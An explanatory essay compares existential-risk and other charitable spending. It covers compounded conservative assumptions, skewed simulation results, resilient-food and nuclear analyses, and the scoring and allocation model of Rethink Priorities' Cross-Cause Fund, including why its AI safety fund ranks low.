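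Duffy's ratings of her own scenarios correct for this problem only when the assumptions are optimistic. She gave a scenario points for each favorable assumption, such as a high chance of having an effect or a small backfire, and called it implausible if it had six or more points. But she labeled scenarios with one point or none "extremely plausible and conservative", although many pessimistic assumptions are also unlikely to all be right.

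*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, written for European food-safety assessors, recommends judging how conservative an assessment is as a whole, preferably by calculating with probabilities, and telling decision-makers how likely the result is to be conservative. A donor would learn more from "there is a 98% chance that the true figure is better than this" than from a list of cautious inputs.

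### Why the mean can be far above the median

A simulation avoids compounding by drawing each input from its whole range. With the ranges above, the median result is 0.4 basis points, but the mean is about 1.04 because a run can exceed the median by several basis points and fall below it by at most 0.4. Only about a quarter of the runs exceed the mean. If the number of further centuries also varies, with 100 and 10,000 as its 10th and 90th percentiles, the mean benefit is about 13 times the median, and only one run in eight exceeds the mean.

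The difference can be far larger. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) studied the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy. They drew each factor at random from the estimates in the literature and multiplied the draws. The mean was 53 million civilizations and the median was 100. The result was below one in 30% of cases, so an empty galaxy would not be surprising given those estimates.

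They also give a simpler example with nine independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the averages gives a one-in-a-billion chance of intelligent life per star, or 100 expected cases among 100 billion stars. If that chance were known exactly, the probability of an empty galaxy would be less than 10<sup>−43</sup>. When the factors vary, that probability is about 21%. The mean number of cases is still 100, but the median is only about 9.

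If the inputs are independent, multiplying their averages gives the correct expected value but doesn't show how often the result is far below that value. Multiplying cautious values doesn't give the correct expected value.

The same asymmetry matters when a donor combines the two estimates of the program. If they are equally likely to be right, the expected reduction in risk is about 4 basis points, at a cost of $304 per present life saved. Averaging the two costs per life would give about $30,600, a hundred times too much, because it gives the most weight to the case where the money saves the fewest people. Nearly all the expected benefit depends on the optimistic estimate being right.

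Some simulations also randomly determine whether humanity survives in each run, as Rethink Priorities did in 2023. The median result is then zero even for the optimistic program, because it would change the outcome in only about ten of 10,000 runs.

### What cancels in a comparison

A donor choosing between two programs needs only the ratio of their benefits, so any input that multiplies both benefits cancels. Suppose two $1 billion programs address the same hazard. The first has a 70% chance of reducing the risk by 1% and a 30% chance of increasing it by 1%, for an expected net reduction of 0.4%. The second has a 90% chance of reducing the risk by 0.5% and a 10% chance of increasing it by 0.5%, for an expected net reduction that is also 0.4%. The programs are equally good whether the baseline risk is 1% or 10%, and whether humanity has 400 more years or 10,000.

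| Input | Two programs on the same hazard | Two programs on different hazards | A program and bed nets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people now alive | Cancels | Cancels | Matters |
| Length of the future | Cancels | Cancels, if survivors face similar futures | Matters, if future people count |
| Baseline risk | Cancels | Matters | Matters |
| Relative reduction | Matters | Matters | Matters |
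| Chance and size of harm | Matters | Matters | Matters |
| Cost | Matters | Matters | Matters |

An error that inflates every relative reduction by the same factor leaves the order unchanged, as with the ranking of institutions. But it changes the comparison with bed nets, because it doesn't affect the estimate for bed nets.

The length of the future no longer cancels out of the comparison when a program does something besides preventing extinction. Clatterbuck gives the example of protective equipment and air filtration, which would help even if no extinction-level pandemic occurred. Suppose program A removes 0.04 basis points of extinction risk, while program B removes 0.02 and also saves 50,000 people from ordinary pandemics. Counting only present people, A saves an expected 32,800 lives and B saves 66,400. Counting future generations too, A is better if humanity can expect to survive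 more than about two more centuries, assuming that the 50,000 rescues don't change the size of later generations.

The value of the future also stops canceling out if one program improves the future that survivors get. Clatterbuck suggests that how humanity persists might matter more than whether it does, because assumptions about growth and later risk change the value of the future so much. A program that cut the later risk from 2% to 1% per century would double the expected number of further centuries. To compare it with a program that only prevents extinction this century, a donor has to estimate the later risk, which is the most influential input in the calculation.

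## AI safety compared with other risk reduction in published analyses

The usual argument for giving to AI safety is that AI accounts for the largest share of existential risk. On Ord's figures, AI accounts for 60% of the total and engineered pandemics for 20%. If the next dollar removed the same fraction of either risk, it would do three times as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity. Any of the following would cancel that advantage:

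- *AI risk is harder to reduce.* The two causes tie if a dollar removes only a third as large a fraction of the AI risk.
- *AI safety already has more money.* With logarithmic returns, the next dollar does a third as much in a field that has already spent three times as much.
- *AI grants are more likely to do harm.* Suppose backfires are as large as successes. If 60% of the AI grants that have any effect help, their net effect is 20% of a success. If 80% of the biosecurity grants help, theirs is 60%, and the causes tie again.

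If all three held at once, biosecurity would be nine times as good. Published comparisons reach opposite conclusions mostly because they make different assumptions about these points or the size of the risks.

### Resilient foods and the loss of industry

The engineer David Denkenberger and colleagues made two of the few direct comparisons between AI safety and general risk-reduction spending. *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry Compared to Artificial General Intelligence Safety* (2021) considers a solar storm, an electromagnetic pulse or a cyberattack that shuts down industry. A companion paper on resilient foods (2022) considers a nuclear winter or an abrupt climate change that ruins harvests. Resilient foods, such as mushrooms, are ones people could produce with little sunlight.

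Either disaster could be existential without killing everyone. In both papers, the danger to the long-term future is that civilization collapses and never recovers. Preparation lowers this danger by keeping more people fed and society working.

Each paper runs its simulation with two sets of inputs, one drawn partly from a survey and one from the judgment of a single author. The results are probabilities that preparation is more cost-effective than AI safety:

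| Preparation | Source of inputs | Next dollar | Later dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resilient foods | Survey of risk researchers | 99% | 86% (100 millionth) |
| Resilient foods | One author | 99% | 95% (100 millionth) |
| Loss of industry | Poll at an effective altruism conference | over 99% | 88% (30 millionth) |
| Loss of industry | One author | 99% | 50% (30 millionth) |

The versions agree about the next dollar because almost nobody had paid for this kind of preparation, so the cheapest and most useful planning was still available. They differ about later dollars. With the author's inputs, by the time preparation for the loss of industry has received $30 million, further spending on it has at most an even chance of being more cost-effective than spending on AI safety.

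These figures are less decisive than they look, because a 99% chance of being more cost-effective doesn't guarantee a higher expected value. If preparation is always worth 2 units per dollar, while AI safety is worth 1 unit with 99% probability and 1,000 units with 1% probability, preparation wins 99% of the time but AI safety is worth more than five times as much on average. Denkenberger and colleagues also warn that uncertainty about the models lowers their confidence. Denkenberger co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a charity that works on this kind of preparation.

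The comparison depends most on how often a collapse would be permanent, which we can't estimate from historical famines. The inputs to Grilo's nuclear estimate imply a 0.055% chance per year of a war that leaves the world unable to grow enough food, or about 1.6% over 30 years. Suppose $100 million of preparation would remove a tenth of the danger from such a famine. If one famine in ten would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, this spending would reduce existential risk by about 16 basis points per $1 billion, more than surveyed researchers expect from an effective project. If the chance is one in a million, as Grilo assumes for extinction, the reduction would be less than 0.0002 basis points per $1 billion.

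The comparison's AI estimates are also out of date. AI safety funders expect to spend about $1.8 billion in 2026, so an additional dollar probably reduces risk less than it did in 2021, which favors food preparation. Shorter timelines to advanced AI favor AI safety. If advanced AI will either end the danger or end humanity within five years, food preparation can only help during those five years. The chance of a famine in that time is about 0.28%, a sixth of the 30-year figure.

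Grilo, who worked as a contractor for Denkenberger's charity, doubts part of its case. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, he argues that distributing food better would save lives more cheaply than building new food industries. If he is right, resilient foods may not even be the most cost-effective way to prevent famine.

### Two analyses that favor AI

Grilo concludes that donors who want to reduce extinction risk should fund work on AI rather than work on nuclear war. His main reason is his estimate that the risk of extinction from nuclear war is about six in a trillion per year. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk from AI works out to about 5 in 100,000 per year. For nuclear grants to be as good as AI grants, the fraction of nuclear risk they remove per dollar would have to be about 8 million times the fraction of AI risk that AI grants remove. No plausible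 difference in tractability, funding or harm could make up for that.

Using the superforecasters' estimate for nuclear war as well makes AI only about five times as risky as nuclear war, and any of the three problems could then reverse the ranking. Grilo's conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on his baseline for nuclear war. He doesn't estimate what an AI grant achieves, because his baseline makes the difference in risk so large that an estimate would probably not change the ranking.

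One objection is that a nuclear war could also change the values of the civilization that recovers. Grilo replies that anyone worried about this should still work on AI, because how people develop AI will probably have more influence on which values last. He also complains that people tend to defend a high estimate of risk with well-understood dangers, such as famine, then retreat to vaguer ones when closer study shows the first to be small. This is a fair criticism of some arguments, but a vague danger can still be real. Grilo himself calls it a crucial question whether near-term extinction risk is a good guide to the long-term importance of nuclear war.

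He would still fund some work on nuclear war, but he thinks donors should judge it by ordinary cost-benefit analysis of the lives it saves.

Greaves and MacAskill's figures in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* imply that AI safety spending saves about 5,000 times as many lives per dollar, in expectation, as biosecurity spending. They suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted AI safety spending lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. Their main estimate of the future is 10<sup>24</sup> lives, so $100 saves a trillion lives in expectation. For biosecurity, they use Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion program to improve health systems, where $100 saves about 200 million.

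Even if only 10<sup>14</sup> people will ever live, AI safety is still far more cost-effective than biosecurity. It saves a life for about $1, while biosecurity costs about $5,000 per life, roughly the same as bed nets.

Most of the 5,000-fold gap comes from the choice of biosecurity program. Greaves and MacAskill's AI figure is 0.1 basis points per $1 billion, at the bottom of the range that surveyed researchers give. Their biosecurity figure is about 0.00002, which implies a baseline risk of about one in 20,000. With the 2% baseline from the conference survey, the gap shrinks to about 12-fold. The rest could disappear if a donor funded a small, targeted biosecurity project instead of a century of hospital improvements. Greaves and MacAskill wanted to show that some spending on the far future beats the best spending on the present, not to rank the two causes, so their biosecurity example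 didn't need to be the best one available.

### How the Cross-Cause Fund divides money

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides pooled donations among eight other funds. Three of these work on catastrophic risks: Sentinel Bio on biosecurity, and Longview Philanthropy's funds for nuclear weapons policy and frontier AI. Three work on animal welfare and two on global health. Donors can also enter their own assumptions in the Donor Compass, a tool with a short quiz and an advanced mode. The new model compares funds that donors can choose, whereas Rethink Priorities' 2023 model compared example projects.

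The model turns estimates for each fund into a division of money in four steps:

1. *Estimate each fund's effects.* Researchers simulate what extra money would achieve in the fund's own units, such as years of human life or years of chicken suffering. They divide the results among six future periods and also estimate how quickly the returns fall as the fund grows.
2. *Define worldviews.* A worldview is a set of answers to questions such as how much animals matter, how much the far future counts, and how to treat risk. The launch version used 14, each with a credence, the probability that Rethink Priorities gives it.
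3. *Score each fund under each worldview.* This puts all the effects on one scale.
4. *Divide the budget.* The model hands out an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, and lowers a fund's score as it receives money. Because the worldviews disagree, the model combines them by several methods, including one that treats them as parties bargaining over the budget, and averages the results.

For each kind of effect, the score in the third step is

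$$\text{score}=w\sum_{t} d_t\,x_t$$

where $w$ is the moral weight of the effect, $x_t$ is its size in period $t$, and $d_t$ is how much the worldview counts that period. A fund's total score adds up all its effects.

In a walkthrough by Rethink Priorities, GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 units of life in the first five years, 910 in the next five, and 325 and 65 in the two periods after that. With weights that fall from 1 to 0.7 over these periods, the sum is about 12,900. Reductions in disability and gains in income bring the total to 20,024. Funds that work on existential risk have effects of about 10<sup>32</sup> life-years in the period after 500 years, so they score about 10<sup>31</sup> even when that period has a weight of only 0.1.

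The walkthrough's next example is a risk-neutral donor with $10 million who cares only about humans, including those in the far future. This donor gives all of it to biosecurity. With $100 million, the donor gives $60 million to biosecurity and $40 million to nuclear policy. The AI fund gets nothing in any of the walkthrough's examples.

### Why the AI fund scores so badly

The donor in these two examples is risk-neutral, so risk aversion can't explain this result. In the March 2026 data, AI ranks third among the catastrophic-risk funds even without risk aversion. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, however, says the Cross-Cause Fund doesn't give everything to AI because many AI projects are speculative and even slight risk aversion favors a wider spread.

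The two sets of scores in the walkthrough help to explain why. One is risk-neutral, and the other uses the upside-skeptical rule, which discounts the top 2.5% of simulated outcomes and then divides the result by the average weight, about 0.978. Multiplying a score by 0.978 therefore recovers the value of what the rule still counts, and subtracting this from the risk-neutral score gives the value that the rule removed. For the AI fund, in units of 10<sup>30</sup>, the calculation is

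$$-27.1\times0.978\approx-26.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.10-(-26.5)=27.6$$

The same calculation for the other funds gives these results, in the same units:

| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-skeptical score | Value removed from the favorable tail | Value of everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biosecurity | 11.2 | −0.518 | 11.7 | −0.51 |
| Nuclear | 11.1 | −0.521 | 11.6 | −0.51 |
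| AI | 1.10 | −27.1 | 27.6 | −26.5 |

The AI fund's favorable tail is worth 2.4 times as much as the biosecurity fund's, which is close to the threefold advantage in the usual argument. But its other outcomes add up to a loss that cancels 96% of this, compared with about 4% for biosecurity. (The calculation is approximate, and the last column subtracts any remaining gains from the losses, so the total modelled harm is at least as large as it shows.)

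If successes and backfires were the same size, the AI fund's scores would mean that slightly over half of its effects are good. For biosecurity, the share could be as high as 96%. But the scores also fit other combinations, such as rare backfires that are much larger than the successes, so the scores alone don't show whether a fund does some harm often or a lot of harm occasionally.

Rethink Priorities explains the negative scores by saying that the most likely outcome is slightly harmful. But a grant can score below zero under this rule even if its most likely outcome is no effect, as the hypothetical $100 million grant did.

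The AI fund's score is the small difference between a large expected gain and a large expected loss, so modest changes in either can reverse the ranking. The fund would do more harm than good in expectation if the loss were 4% larger, match biosecurity if it were 38% smaller, and be the best of the three if it were halved. Nobody can estimate the harm from AI safety grants to within 38%, and people in the field still disagree on whether past work has done more good than harm.

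The model may also miss some of the harm. Rethink Priorities notes that one badly judged action can damage related work, especially in policy, and thinks this matters most for AI because several groups are trying to influence the same governments. The model treats grants as separate, so it doesn't include this effect. It also doesn't distinguish between a fund whose projects become less likely to succeed as the fund grows and one whose projects become more likely to backfire.

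The AI fund's large modelled loss also makes its score very sensitive to how a donor combines different attitudes to risk. If a donor averages the risk-neutral and upside-skeptical scores, weighted by their credence in each, the AI fund's average becomes negative once credence in the upside-skeptical rule exceeds about 4%. The threshold for biosecurity is about 96%.

By contrast, the risk-neutral scores for biosecurity and nuclear policy differ by only 1%, though that is enough to determine where the first $10 million goes. A risk-neutral donor would turn to the AI fund only after the returns in both other funds had fallen by about 90%. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that small changes in how extinction risk is divided among AI, pandemics and nuclear war can move a significant part of the money. On the home page for its *Cross-Cause Fund*, it tells donors to trust the division among these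 three funds less than the rest of the allocation.

Grilo's baseline shows how much depends on that division. If the nuclear fund's score is proportional to the risk of extinction from nuclear war, and the model uses a risk similar to the superforecasters' median for the years to 2100, about 1 in 100,000 per year, then using Grilo's estimate instead would divide the score by about 1.6 million. The AI fund would then be about 160,000 times as good as the nuclear fund.

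These scores use data from March 31, 2026, and the model has changed since. Rethink Priorities now uses six methods to combine worldviews, down from nine. It has replaced the single weight for each future period with separate factors for effects that fade and effects whose direction is unpredictable. It logs later corrections separately, so donors should check the current fund data before relying on the March ranking.

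### The actual allocation

The walkthrough's donors hold one to three views, while the real fund combines many more. At the May launch, 46% of the recommended allocation went to animal welfare and the other 54% to global health and all catastrophic risks combined. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round paid out more than $700,000.

Animal welfare did well partly because some projects help many animals at low cost, and partly because researchers can observe their effects more easily than a reduction in extinction risk. Catastrophic-risk funds did worse than in the walkthrough's risk-neutral examples because many of the worldviews exclude the assumptions that favor these funds. Five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total credence, gave no weight to anything more than a century away.

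The real allocation is therefore a compromise between moral views as well as an estimate of which fund does the most good. For a donor who is confident in one view, the Donor Compass is a better guide than the overall split. Even for a donor who cares only about extinction, AI's share doesn't measure how AI safety compares with biosecurity, because that share also depends on attitudes to risk and the far future.

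### How AI changes the value of other causes

AI also affects the comparison indirectly. If AI kills everyone in ten years, most of the benefit of preventing a pandemic in twenty years disappears. If AI instead makes vaccines much faster to develop, some biosecurity projects may become unnecessary and others far more effective.

At launch, the fund handled all this by cutting the scores of every fund outside AI safety by 40%. Marcus Davis, who heads Rethink Priorities, said he based the figure on his own judgment and the answers of several people he had asked informally. They worked on AI or on comparing causes, and some were at AI companies. He called the figure an approximation and hoped to replace it with a formal survey.

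A reader, Chris Leong, doubted that 46% should go to animal charities when AI might soon transform the world. Davis replied that raising the cut to 90% would give little more to AI and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, because the cut also applies to biosecurity and nuclear policy. The March scores suggest why. With the cut set to zero, as in the walkthrough, the biosecurity fund's risk-neutral score is 11.2 and the AI fund's is 1.10. A 40% cut lowers the biosecurity fund's score to 6.7, still six times the AI fund's, and a 90% cut lowers it to 1.12, almost the same as the AI fund's. So even a donor who thinks AI will destroy 90% of the value of all other work wouldn't clearly prefer the AI fund on these data.

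Applying the same cut to every cause other than AI safety is hard to defend. Leong suggested that biosecurity experts could adapt to a world with advanced AI more easily than animal advocates could. Davis added that some AI catastrophes would involve engineered pathogens, so measures such as stockpiling protective equipment reduce AI risk directly. If they are right, biosecurity should receive a smaller cut than animal welfare, or none.

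Rethink Priorities has since given each fund its own multiplier, which can be above 1 if AI is likely to make the fund's work more effective. The model now accounts separately for the chance that extinction cuts a fund's effects short. This is an improvement because it distinguishes work that AI makes obsolete from work whose benefits would be lost if humanity died out. The multipliers are still guesses, and a donor who also adjusts them for extinction risk would count that risk twice.

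### Criticisms of the model

Other criticisms concern the far future. Clara Torres Latorre, another reader, pointed out that it matters greatly whether a worldview gives the period after 500 years no weight or very little. Laura Duffy agreed. She also called it a weakness that the model mostly assumes a time of perils, since the future might not follow that path.

Dropping the assumption would shrink the scores of all three catastrophic-risk funds by roughly the same proportion. They could easily fall below global health, but their ranking against one another would stay about the same unless AI itself ends the time of perils. In that case, AI safety work might improve the future as well as make it more likely to happen.

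Grilo asked why the model includes effects centuries from now but leaves out soil animals, even though changes in farming could affect enormous numbers of them. Duffy answered that researchers already have methods for modelling extinction risk and that most people at least agree extinction would be bad, whereas nobody knows whether the effect on soil animals is good or bad. A third reader, Nick Laing, would have left out both soil animals and effects centuries from now.

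Duffy's distinction fits biosecurity better than AI. People who agree that extinction is bad may still not know whether a particular grant makes it less likely. In the March scores, the AI fund's modelled harm cancels almost all of its modelled benefit, so the direction of its effect is nearly as uncertain as the direction of farming's effect on soil animals.

Laing also worried that the research team might be biased. He argued that half of its members had advocated for animal welfare and none had a special interest in global health, though he based this on an AI model's ranking of their past work. Davis replied that the people Laing listed weren't the main contributors and that the project's leader had started out in global health. Davis also said he didn't consider any organization in effective altruism unbiased, including his own, and asked critics to identify specific inputs that looked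 wrong. Rethink Priorities has also received grants from Longview, which runs two of the funds it scores. That could bias it toward Longview's funds, but it doesn't obviously explain why it ranked Longview's AI fund far below Longview's nuclear fund.

Grilo questioned a specific input in an exchange about the first payout from Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund. He asked why the model used the average cost-effectiveness of a charity's cage-free hen campaigns instead of the marginal figure. Duffy said the team had combined two estimates and cut one by 70% to allow for diminishing returns, but had found no good marginal estimate. Cutting the other by 70% too would lower the combined figure from about 10 hens per dollar to about 5. Animal welfare would then look less cost-effective relative to everything else, but the comparison between AI and biosecurity wouldn't change.

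### General spending and mixed portfolios

The Cross-Cause Fund's model can't yet compare AI safety with most general spending because it covers neither food resilience nor efforts to improve institutions. Rethink Priorities is considering funds for protecting democracy and slowing climate change, and may later add funds for research into which causes to support.

The earlier estimates of general spending also don't show whether a donor's next dollar would do more in those areas than in AI safety. They range from 0.025 basis points per $1 billion for Shulman and Thornley's mixed program to as much as 100 for the Effective Institutions Project's work on institutions.

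The advantage of general spending is that it acts on several risks at once. On Ord's figures, a program that removes 0.6% of all existential risk does as much as an AI program that removes 1% of the AI risk. On the superforecasters' figures, the general program needs to remove only 0.38% of the total. Better institutions might achieve this if the same failures of government make every risk worse. The case for resilient foods is weaker, since they would help after a nuclear winter or a volcanic eruption but do little against a hostile AI.

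A mixed portfolio can be best even for someone who accepts the usual argument for prioritizing AI safety. The next dollar does equal good everywhere when total spending on each hazard is proportional to its risk. This assumes that doubling total spending on any hazard reduces its risk by the same fraction, and that grants are equally likely to backfire for every hazard. The table shows the resulting shares for three hazards, using the superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk.

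| Hazard | Share on Ord's figures | Share on the superforecasters' figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 74% | 82% |
| Engineered pandemics | 25% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 16% |

AI's share is similar in both columns, while the shares for pandemics and nuclear war differ by a factor of more than ten. People who disagree about the smaller risks can therefore still agree that most of the money should go to AI, as long as they think AI grants are about as effective and as safe as the others. The March scores suggest that AI grants may be less safe.

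The shares apply to all the money that a field will have, so a donor with $10,000 doesn't need to divide it in these proportions. The whole sum should go to AI safety if that field has less than its share, or to biosecurity or nuclear policy if AI safety already has more.
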